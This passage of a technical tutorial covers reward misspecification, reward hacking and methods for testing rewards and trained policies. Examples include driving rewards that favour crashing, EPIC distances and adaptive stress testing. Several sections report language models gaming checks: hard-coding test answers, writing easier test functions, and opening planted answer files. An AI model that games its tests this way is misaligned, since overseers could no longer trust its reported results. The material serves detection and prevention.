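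The experiment included two deliberate loopholes. In 305 runs, the instructions mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show it, so the model could write its own, easier version. In the other 20 runs, the model could see a few example tests and earn full reward by hard-coding their answers. Each solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole allowed.

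A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied even between runs with identical settings.

Hacking tended to start earlier when the model generated more answers per problem. Training can only reinforce a hack after the model has produced one. If the model exploits the loophole in 1% of its answers at first, the chance of at least one hack is 15% with 16 answers to a problem and 47% with 64.

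Starting with the easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. The training method, GRPO, helps to explain this. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If all answers compile and a share $p$ of them earns the full reward, each of those answers gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

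When a hack is the only success among 16 answers to a hard problem, its advantage is 3.9. If eight other answers solve the problem properly, the hack's advantage is only 0.9. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on easy problems first is risky because it leaves the hard problems together at the end, where there are few correct answers to lower the hacks' advantage.

SimHack itself is a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model. For each problem it tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else. It draws a batch of outcomes, updates the probabilities and repeats. The update has the form

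$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities and $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including those that spread from one problem to another. SimHack learns both from a few real training runs.

After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, Deng and colleagues predicted the onset of hacking for eight untried training set-ups of the larger one. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and took much more compute. Both methods have zero error on one of the eight set-ups, probably because hacking never took over and every run counted as ending at the last step. Without that set-up, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

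They then used SimHack to choose four problem orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four comparison orders. The comparison slightly favors SimHack, since one of the comparison orders put the problems most prone to hacking first and another put the easy ones first.

SimHack also estimates which problems spread hacking to others. In the runs with visible examples, the top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. One of the model's answers returned the right number for three grid sizes, including 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and zero for every other size. Such blatant hard-coding was rare at first, much rarer than ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually became dominant.

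These results come from two known loopholes that the researchers could detect automatically. SimHack needs labelled examples of a hack before it can predict anything, so it can't warn of an exploit that nobody has noticed.

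## Checking the reward before training

An engineer can find many flaws in a reward without training a policy. The reward function is a formula, so the engineer can calculate the total reward for an imagined run in a few minutes. If an obvious failure scores higher than a good run, the reward is wrong.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that work for rewards and cost functions alike.

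| Check | What the engineer does | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a method instead of an outcome and have no safety proof or good argument behind them | Fault |
| 2. Preference order | Score two runs where people agree which is better | Fault |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Calculate how much risk of a disaster the reward accepts | Fault |
| 4. Loopholes | Score a run that contains a suspicious behaviour, then the same run with only that behaviour removed | Fault |
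| 5. Missing attributes | Look for outcomes that people care about but no term measures | Warning |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Ask whether someone tuned the reward until the policy looked right | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | Write down the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions that end a run | Warning |

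A failed comparison of two runs is hard to dispute because it is a counterexample. The shaping check is less clear-cut because deciding which terms count as shaping is partly subjective, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge.

A warning means the engineer should look more closely. For example, a driving reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Deleting the collision term would leave injuries unpenalised, and deleting the repair term would do the same for ordinary wear. It is better to remove car damage from the collision penalty. Trial and error is acceptable when the engineer is tuning a separate shaping term, or when watching a policy changes the engineer's mind about what the task requires.

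### The review of 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen clearly used shaping, two arguably did and four did not. The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

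They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. Eight used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions. Eight research teams explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error.

For nine of the ten rewards, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher return. One of these, from a 2018 system called CIRL, subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian but adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 20 km/h, half a second of driving offsets the penalty.

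These returns depend on assumptions, such as the length of a route when a paper did not give one. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where a crash does no real harm. The review dates from 2021, but in 2024 Abouelazm and colleagues repeated its warning about crashing and called for a framework for validating driving rewards.

### Checking the plant's draft reward

The draft reward for the invented cooling plant charges €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, €2 per compressor start and €2 per degree-hour of discomfort. The table shows the scores this reward gives to five imagined days. Any building manager would rank the ordinary day first.

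| Day | Electricity | Starts | Degree-hours | Score at €2 per degree-hour | Score at €4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 kWh | 6 | 0.5 | −133 | −134 |
| Switched off all day | 0 | 0 | 40 | −80 | −160 |
| Switched off at 15:00 | 400 kWh | 5 | 12 | −114 | −138 |
| Rooms colder than necessary | 800 kWh | 6 | 0 | −172 | −172 |
| Compressors constantly restarting | 580 kWh | 40 | 0.5 | −197 | −198 |

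The draft fails because, at €2 per degree-hour, switching the plant off all day scores −80, which is €53 better than the ordinary day. A policy trained on this reward could learn to leave the plant off, and more training would only make it do so more reliably.

To find the lowest acceptable price $w$ for a degree-hour, the engineer sets the two scores equal:

$$0.20 \times 600 + 2 \times 6 + 0.5w = 40w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{132}{39.5} \approx 3.34$$

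The ordinary day scores better than the shutdown when the price is above about €3.34. But switching off at 15:00 still scores better than the ordinary day until the price reaches about €3.65, so €3.50 would be too low. The engineer therefore adopts €4.

The manager had valued a degree-hour at €1 to €4, so the new price is at the top of that range. This suggests that a single price is too simple. The manager was thinking of one extra degree-hour on a normal day, and 40 degree-hours in one day are probably worse for tenants than one degree-hour on each of 40 days.

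### How much risk a reward accepts

Comparing two certain outcomes says nothing about gambles. Suppose outcome A is worse than B, and B is worse than C. The indifference point is the probability $p$ at which a gamble between C and A is worth the same as getting B for certain:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here $G$ is the undiscounted return. For driving, A is a crash, B is staying parked and C is a successful trip.

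Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10 km drive, and any crash happens at 5 km. A successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns $5 - c$, where $c$ is the crash penalty. With a penalty of 15, a crash scores −10, so the indifference point between driving and parking is one successful trip for every crash. Those two trips cover 10 + 5 = 15 km, so under this reward driving scores no worse than parking even if the car crashes once every 15 km.

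For any penalty above 5, the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c-5}{10}$$

and the distance per crash is $10 \times (c-5)/10 + 5 = c$ kilometres. If the engineer wants driving to be worthwhile only when crashes are rarer than one per million kilometres, the penalty has to be 1,000,000.

Published penalties are much less strict than this. The seven rewards that score a crash above parking would favour driving even if every trip ended in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points for the other two. The stricter one would still favour driving at crash rates up to about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17.

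The more lenient reward is the one quoted earlier for crossing intersections, which gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arriving. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit takes 100 steps and scores −1. Ignoring the small step penalty during a crossing, the indifference point is 4.5 successful crossings per crash. Crossing would therefore score higher on average than waiting even if almost one attempt in five ended in a collision.

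A designer can also set the penalty in dollars. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger, then even ignoring all other costs, driving is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one death per 11.6 million kilometres.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the plant's revised reward. Suppose running the compressors close to their limit saves €10 on a hot day but may trip the plant and leave it off all day. The reward is −124 if the plant stays on, −160 if it trips, and −134 if the compressors run normally. Running close to the limit and running normally have equal expected reward when the chance of a trip is 28%, a risk no owner would accept to save €10. Charging an extra €1,000 for each trip would lower this break-even chance to about 1%.

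### Whether a large penalty stops learning

A penalty of 1,000,000 for crashing may prevent the car from ever learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it earns more reward by parking than by driving, and it may learn to stay parked and never practise driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that this problem comes from the policy's current skill, and that the reward should describe the task regardless of how well the policy performs. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is then a temporary shaping term, and the policy is learning from the true reward by the end of training.

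This argument is sensible, but they left testing it to future work. A second difficulty is that a good policy rarely crashes, so training contains few examples of the penalty. At one crash per million kilometres, Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of training would include about 1,600 crashes, but a thousandth of that distance would include only one or two. With so few, a limit on the crash rate, with a multiplier adjusted during training, may work better than a huge fixed penalty, though this method also requires crashes to learn from.

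### Turning the checks into automated tests

Engineers change rewards often, so a check done once by hand soon goes out of date. Because a reward function is code, engineers can test it the way software developers test other code, with unit tests. These are small programs that run after every change and report an error if a result is wrong.

**Written trajectories.** Each of the five days in the table becomes a file that lists electricity, starts and temperatures for all 96 steps. The test scores each file with the reward function and fails unless the ordinary day scores highest by a set margin. It needs no simulator and runs in a fraction of a second. The files should include mediocre days as well as disasters, because a reward can rank the best and worst days correctly and still misrank the ones in between.

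Short scripted policies can test the reward by trying to cheat, and unlike a written trajectory, they can react to the simulator. For the plant, one script could overheat a room to end the run early, another could cool only the corner around the thermostat, and a third could restart the sensors whenever the rooms get hot. Each should score worse than the plant's current controller. For a car, a useful script drives away from the destination. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that many progress rewards are based on speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn them while driving the wrong way.

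Each script has to be designed to test for a particular weakness in the reward. The BIRD team's comparison of a scripted expert with a random policy rejected no rewards, but its scripted hopping and rocking humanoids exposed a flaw.

**Limits on each term.** If the plant can use at most 60 kWh in 15 minutes, the electricity term must lie between −€12 and 0 at every step. A value outside that range probably means a wrong unit or a broken meter. A missing temperature should cause an error instead of counting as zero discomfort. Scoring the same day in 5-minute and 15-minute steps is also a useful check, since the daily totals should agree.

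Every change to the reward, the simulator, the discount factor or the step length should trigger a rerun of the test. If electricity rises from €0.20 to €0.25 per kilowatt-hour and somebody updates only that number, the ordinary day scores −164, while switching the plant off still scores −160. The shutdown is best again, so the test fails.

The test has to compare sets of runs as well as individual ones, because comparing only single runs misses some preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway and another that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. If the reward is the share of the route covered, both services average 0.5, although most people would prefer the second.

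### EPIC and the distance between two rewards

Written runs cover only a few situations. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two whole reward functions without training a policy. An engineer can use it to measure how much an edit changed a reward, or how closely a reward learned from data matches a trusted one.

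EPIC starts with a sample of steps, each consisting of a situation $s$, an action $a$ and the next situation $s'$. For a reward $R$, let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a step from situation $s$ when the action and the next situation are random, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m(s)$ over random situations. EPIC first rewrites each reward in a standard form:

$$\tilde{R}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right)$$

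This removes potential-based shaping. Raising the potential $\Phi(s)$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewritten rewards over the sampled steps and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. It does not change when a reward is multiplied by a positive number, or when potential-based shaping or a constant is added at every step.

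EPIC ignores any constant added to the reward at every step. This is correct for runs that never end, as Gleave and colleagues assume. When a policy can end a run early, however, the constant can determine whether crashing earns more reward than waiting. If the sample contains only ordinary steps, the EPIC distance between two rewards that differ only by a constant will be zero, even if they lead to opposite behaviour.

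The EPIC distance can also be small when a change to the reward is important. Suppose the plant's electricity term has a standard deviation of €1 per step, and its discomfort term, priced at €2 per degree-hour, has a standard deviation of €0.50. Suppose also that electricity depends only on the action, discomfort depends only on the resulting temperature, and the two are independent in the sample. If the price of discomfort rises to €4 per degree-hour, the old and new rewards have a correlation of 0.95 and an EPIC distance of only 0.16. Yet this change determines whether switching the plant off earns more reward than an ordinary day of operation.

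### How well EPIC predicts the trained policy

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze with four rewards learned from data. Two had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on them scored about −5.5, nearly as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27 and −31. The pattern held when the researchers moved the maze's wall and trained new policies.

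Comparing rewards directly can also reveal a flaw that isn't visible in a trained policy's behavior. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy goes to A, so it looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, even though people prefer B.

The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except at a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The distance between the two was 0.02 on a sample from random actions, which rarely reach that spot, and practically zero on a sample from an expert's actions. Mixing the two kinds of action raised it to 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage scored about −30.

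They also proved an upper limit on the return lost by training on the wrong reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ grows when the sample poorly covers the steps that the best policies take. This limit is loose. A policy that earns a typical reward at every step has a return of about $\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$, so the limit is of little use unless the distance is well below 1/16.

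### Later refinements

EPIC pairs situations at random, so it scores steps that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. A reward learned from data gives arbitrary values to such steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to pick mostly possible steps. DARD worked better on learned rewards. On a simulated robot arm, EPIC rated a reward whose policy scored 33 as slightly closer to the true reward than one whose policy scored 82, while DARD ranked them correctly. DARD works poorly when all nearby steps earn almost the same reward, as with very short time steps, because noise then dominates the comparison.

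*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. These distances give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss. EPIC lacks the lower bound and can be above zero for rewards that always rank policies identically. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

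STARC is harder to use on a larger problem. On another simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues suspect that sampling noise adds up instead of cancelling out. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. EPIC has a similar practical limit. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that its exact calculation needs every possible step and is feasible only in small environments.

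Distances between rewards are also easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1 and puts almost all pairs of rewards near 0.5, but its formula gives 0.71 for two unrelated rewards. In either case, a middling distance means that the two rewards have little in common, not that one is half right.

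### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

All these distances compare one reward with another. On a new project, the engineer has no formula for the true objective and can only compare drafts of the reward with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest that if several methods produce similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the methods are independent, but two drafts that rely on the same faulty meter can agree closely and both be wrong.

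The tests cover only the failures that their writers think of. Nobody would have written a test for the Riverraid bug, because nobody knew about it. Even if the plant's policy had only two options at each step, a day of 96 steps would allow about 8 × 10²⁸ different sequences of actions. Training searches these far more widely than an engineer can by writing tests. When training finds a new failure, the engineer can save that run as another test, which will show if a later version of the reward leads to the same behaviour.

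## Testing the trained policy for unintended behaviour

The engineer has to test the finished policy as well as the reward, starting with cheap, harmless tests and leaving the real equipment until last.

| Test | What it can catch | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metrics | Outcomes that the reward measures badly or leaves out | The return rises while a held-out metric gets worse |
| Log of each reward term | One term that dominates the return | A shaping term supplies most of the improvement |
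| Results for each use case | A failing case hidden by the average | One use case gets worse as the average improves |
| Watching selected runs | Loopholes and simulator bugs | The highest-scoring runs don't look like good operation |
| Changed conditions, or a second simulator | Reliance on quirks of the training simulator | A small change causes a large loss |
| Supervised trials on the hardware | Delays, noise and wear that the simulator lacks | The equipment responds differently from the simulation |
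| Running alongside the old controller, without authority | Faulty inputs and situations missing from training | Extreme commands in ordinary situations |
| Limited release | Effects of the policy's own actions on real equipment and people | More complaints or manual overrides |

### Held-out metrics and the log of reward terms

Suppose the example cooling plant's reward measures discomfort only in rooms that have a thermostat. The simulator also calculates the temperatures of the other rooms, but the engineer keeps them out of the reward. The table shows daily results at four points in training, with discomfort priced at €4 per degree-hour.

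| Training steps | Return | Electricity | Starts | Degree-hours, rooms with thermostats | Degree-hours, other rooms (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −146 | 640 kWh | 7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 million | −134 | 600 kWh | 6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 million | −126 | 560 kWh | 6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 million | −109 | 480 kWh | 6 | 0.3 | 9.0 |

After 5 million steps, every term in the reward has improved or stayed level, but discomfort in the other rooms has grown thirteenfold. The only hint of this in the log of reward terms is that electricity use falls by a fifth with no loss of measured comfort, a saving large enough to need an explanation.

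A held-out metric loses its value as a test if the engineer uses it to choose a training checkpoint or keeps editing the reward until the metric improves. At least one metric should be kept for the final test. Tenant complaints suit this purpose because no simulator produces them.

### Choosing which runs to watch

If a policy exploits a loophole in 1% of its runs, an engineer who watches 20 random runs has an 82% chance of missing it. Sorting the runs by return makes the loophole easier to find, since runs that exploit it should appear near the top if it increases the return substantially.

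Other runs worth listing are those with the most extreme value of each reward term, the shortest ones, and those whose actions differ most from the current controller's. The frozen plane in Riverraid would have stood out on several of these lists. A few random runs are still worth watching, because some unwanted behaviour earns no extra reward. A person should watch the runs, because the vision model in the BIRD study was poor at judging the best policies.

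Changing the conditions tests whether good results depend on a fault in the simulator. For the plant, the engineer might make the concrete warm up faster, let one sensor read 1 °C too high, or replay the weather of a different year. A policy that relies on simulated concrete staying cold for days will lose much of its advantage when the concrete warms faster. The engineer should test the current controller under the same changes, because a heatwave worsens any controller's results. The Tartu team's red-light detours became apparent when the policies drove in a different simulator from the one used for training.

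### Falsification

Instead of waiting for a failure to turn up, an engineer can have a program search for one. Control engineers call this falsification. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes the usual procedure:

1. The engineer writes the safety requirement as a formula over time.
2. The program picks an input signal, such as a day of weather, and runs the system with it.
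3. It calculates the robustness, which is the margin by which the run met the requirement.
4. If the robustness is negative, the run violated the requirement and the search has succeeded.
5. Otherwise the program picks another input and repeats, until it finds a violation or uses up its budget.

If the plant's server room must stay below 27 °C, the robustness of a run is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(27 - T_t)$$

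where $T_t$ is the room's temperature at step $t$. A day that peaks at 24.5 °C has a robustness of 2.5, and one that peaks at 27.4 °C has −0.4. An optimiser such as simulated annealing changes the weather a little at a time and mostly keeps the changes that reduce the margin. It needs only the inputs and outputs, so it works on a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Falsification searches for the worst case, which may be unrealistic. Without limits on the input, the search will soon produce conditions such as an afternoon temperature of 60 °C. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

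### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The system under test stays fixed, and a second learner controls its surroundings:

1. The simulator starts from a chosen situation.
2. At each step, the learner picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement.
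3. The system under test responds as it would in operation.
4. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
5. The learner receives a reward and adjusts its next choices.

The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

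Here $R_E$ is zero or a positive bonus, $d$ measures how far the run stayed from failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in situation $s$. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest return. For example, a failure that needs three one-in-twenty events has a log-probability of −9.0, so it scores higher than one that needs two one-in-a-thousand events, which has −13.8.

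*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows how to set up adaptive stress testing for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart. The learner doing the testing pushes the cart with small random-looking forces, and the network fails if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track.

They point out that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the probability of every other one. This holds only if the search found the most likely path, which they concede it may not have. The bound also applies to each path separately and doesn't limit their total probability. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, ten thousand other paths at one in ten million each would still add up to one in a thousand.

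### How the search's own reward misleads it

The reward for the search is also a proxy, and it can go wrong in familiar ways, such as through a badly chosen penalty. Suppose an uneventful day has a log-probability of −50 and the most likely failure has −80, with $R_E = 0$. If the penalty $d$ for an uneventful day is only 20, that day scores −70 and the failure scores −80, so the search settles on a harmless run and the engineer may conclude that the policy is safe. In this example, $d$ must exceed 30 for the failure to score higher. Koren and colleagues use at least 10,000 for the pole.

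A second problem is that a collision counts as a success for the search no matter who caused it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tends to produce accidents that no car could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They therefore added two things to the reward: a formal definition of proper driving, which steers the search towards accidents preceded by a mistake by the car, and a measure of how much each failure differs from the others.

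*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a stricter test of blame. It replays the scene with a reference driver model and attributes the collision to the tested system only if the reference driver would have avoided it. The result depends on how skilled the model is, but the engineer at least has to state the standard of driving used for comparison.

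The original reward also doesn't account for severity, so a server room at 27.1 °C counts the same as one at 40 °C. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a version that rewards both severity and likelihood. This helps when some failures are more severe than others, but it adds another weight to choose.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its rules come from optimising a stated cost, though not from training a neural network by trial and error. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so the researchers had to search for failures without access to its internal workings. They counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet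 vertically.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In one typical case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the instruction to climb was based on an outdated position. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

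Some of the other cases found depended on flaws in the simulator. In several, one aircraft suddenly dived or climbed towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model assumes, because real pilots get an earlier traffic warning that the simulator left out.

The figure of 18% is the success rate of the search, and it must not be read as a failure rate. Failure rates come from ordinary random sampling, which Lee and colleagues report from separate studies:

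| Set of simulated encounters | Number | Near-collisions per 10,000, older system (TCAS) | Near-collisions per 10,000, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Second set | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Third set | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X did better on every set, but its failure rate differed by a factor of about 100 between the first and third sets. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

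Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in identical encounters and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other succeeded. In 2,700 encounters, they found near-collisions with ACAS X but not TCAS from 10 starting situations, and the reverse from 22. Some of the near-collisions with ACAS X alone happened because it warns later to reduce unnecessary alarms, which sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

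The same design would suit the cooling plant. Engineers could search over weather, occupancy and sensor errors for days on which the new policy overheats a room and the current controller does not.

### Detecting departures from a trusted policy

All these tests need a definition of failure. If nobody can write one, an engineer can still check whether a new policy behaves differently from one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this comparison, Polynomaly, from their traffic and epidemic simulators. The comparison matters most where behaviour shifts suddenly as the policy's neural network grows.

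The detectors run the new policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities it gives to each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The policy's score is either the average difference over the run or the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

The table shows how often a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

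| Flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed counts only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed replaces travel time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
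| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and none is best on all of them. The car that never merges, in the third row, barely shows up in either average. The samples are also small, with only 21 pairs of policies behind the first row, and one of the researchers decided alone which policies were problematic.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first task, all three detectors reach 0.824 at their best threshold. A detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, because 7 of the 10 policies are problematic.

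A more basic limit of the approach is that the trusted policy is only moderately good, so a better policy must also differ from it. A large distance between the two policies is a reason to inspect the runs, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement.

### Planted flaws and detectors that read training logs

Recent work on detecting reward hacking mostly concerns language models, but two of its methods would also apply to controllers. Both begin by planting a flaw, so the researchers know what a detector should find.

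Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model with scores from a larger one. They added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Their test environment, CHERRL, records the score with and without the bonus. They count hacking as starting when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass a threshold.

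Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It started earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Rarer features took longer to spread, so a short test run could easily have missed the hacking.

Wang and colleagues then gave several detectors the training logs without the clean score. Two fixed monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six runs. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was, and narrowed down when it began. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Since all six runs contained hacking, the comparison does not measure false alarms.

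Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instead planted exploits in the environment. They gave language models text games and a simulated file system that contained, for example, a hidden file with the answer. A program flagged any use of a planted exploit, such as opening this file. Across twelve models and 21 games, the hack rate averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% by model. In separate tests with five models, the rate mostly rose as the games got harder, and forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate hacking.

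These models were already trained, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a chiller policy would find a loophole. But an engineer could apply the same technique by leaving one known flaw in a copy of the plant's simulator, such as a sensor restart that hides hot rooms, and logging every use of it. If a policy trained on that copy exploits the flaw and the ordinary tests don't detect it, those tests need improving. Passing this check is encouraging only for flaws similar to the planted one.

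### How much testing a claim needs

A policy that passes every test may still fail too often. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a test produces no failures. To support a claim of at most one failure per million kilometres, a car has to drive about three million kilometres without a failure. The required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres if one failure occurs and 6.3 million if two occur.

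A car that only just meets the claim, with a true rate of one failure per million kilometres, has a 5% chance of passing this test by driving three million kilometres without a failure. A car that fails once per ten million kilometres still has only a 74% chance. The test is therefore practical only for a system much safer than the claim.

Suppose the grid operator requires the invented plant to succeed in at least 95% of requests. Supporting a claim that it does takes about 60 requests without a failure. At ten requests a year, the plant would need six years to receive that many. A simulator could run 60 requests in minutes, but this would test only the simulated plant.

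The formula also assumes independent trials. The plant's 96 decisions in a day are not independent, so they don't count as 96 trials, and ten days of one heatwave are closer to one trial than to ten. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count restarts. Retraining and retesting until a version passes is also unreliable, because if ten versions all have exactly the maximum allowed failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

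### Importance sampling

Simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur can greatly reduce testing. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 100,000 km, and the car fails only in these events. One failure per million kilometres is then one failure in every ten events. By the rule of three, the claim that the car fails less often than this can be supported by about 30 simulated events without a collision, instead of three million kilometres.

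Importance sampling is the general version. The simulator draws situations from a distribution $q$ that makes dangerous ones common, and each failure counts in proportion to how probable it really is:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose each run covers one kilometre and a pedestrian steps out in half of 1,000 runs. Each collision in the runs with a pedestrian gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. If 25 of those runs end in a collision, the estimated rate is 25 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one collision per two million kilometres. At that rate, ordinary driving would take about 50 million kilometres to produce 25 collisions.

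The method depends on knowing the true probabilities. If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the failure rate doubles, and the test would not reveal it.

The sampled situations must also include every important kind of failure. Suppose low sun blinds the camera once every 100,000 km and the car crashes each time. The true failure rate is then 21 times the estimate. The 500 runs without a pedestrian would have a 0.5% chance of including such a crash. If one occurred, its weight would be about 2, and the estimate would rise to about one failure every 500 km.

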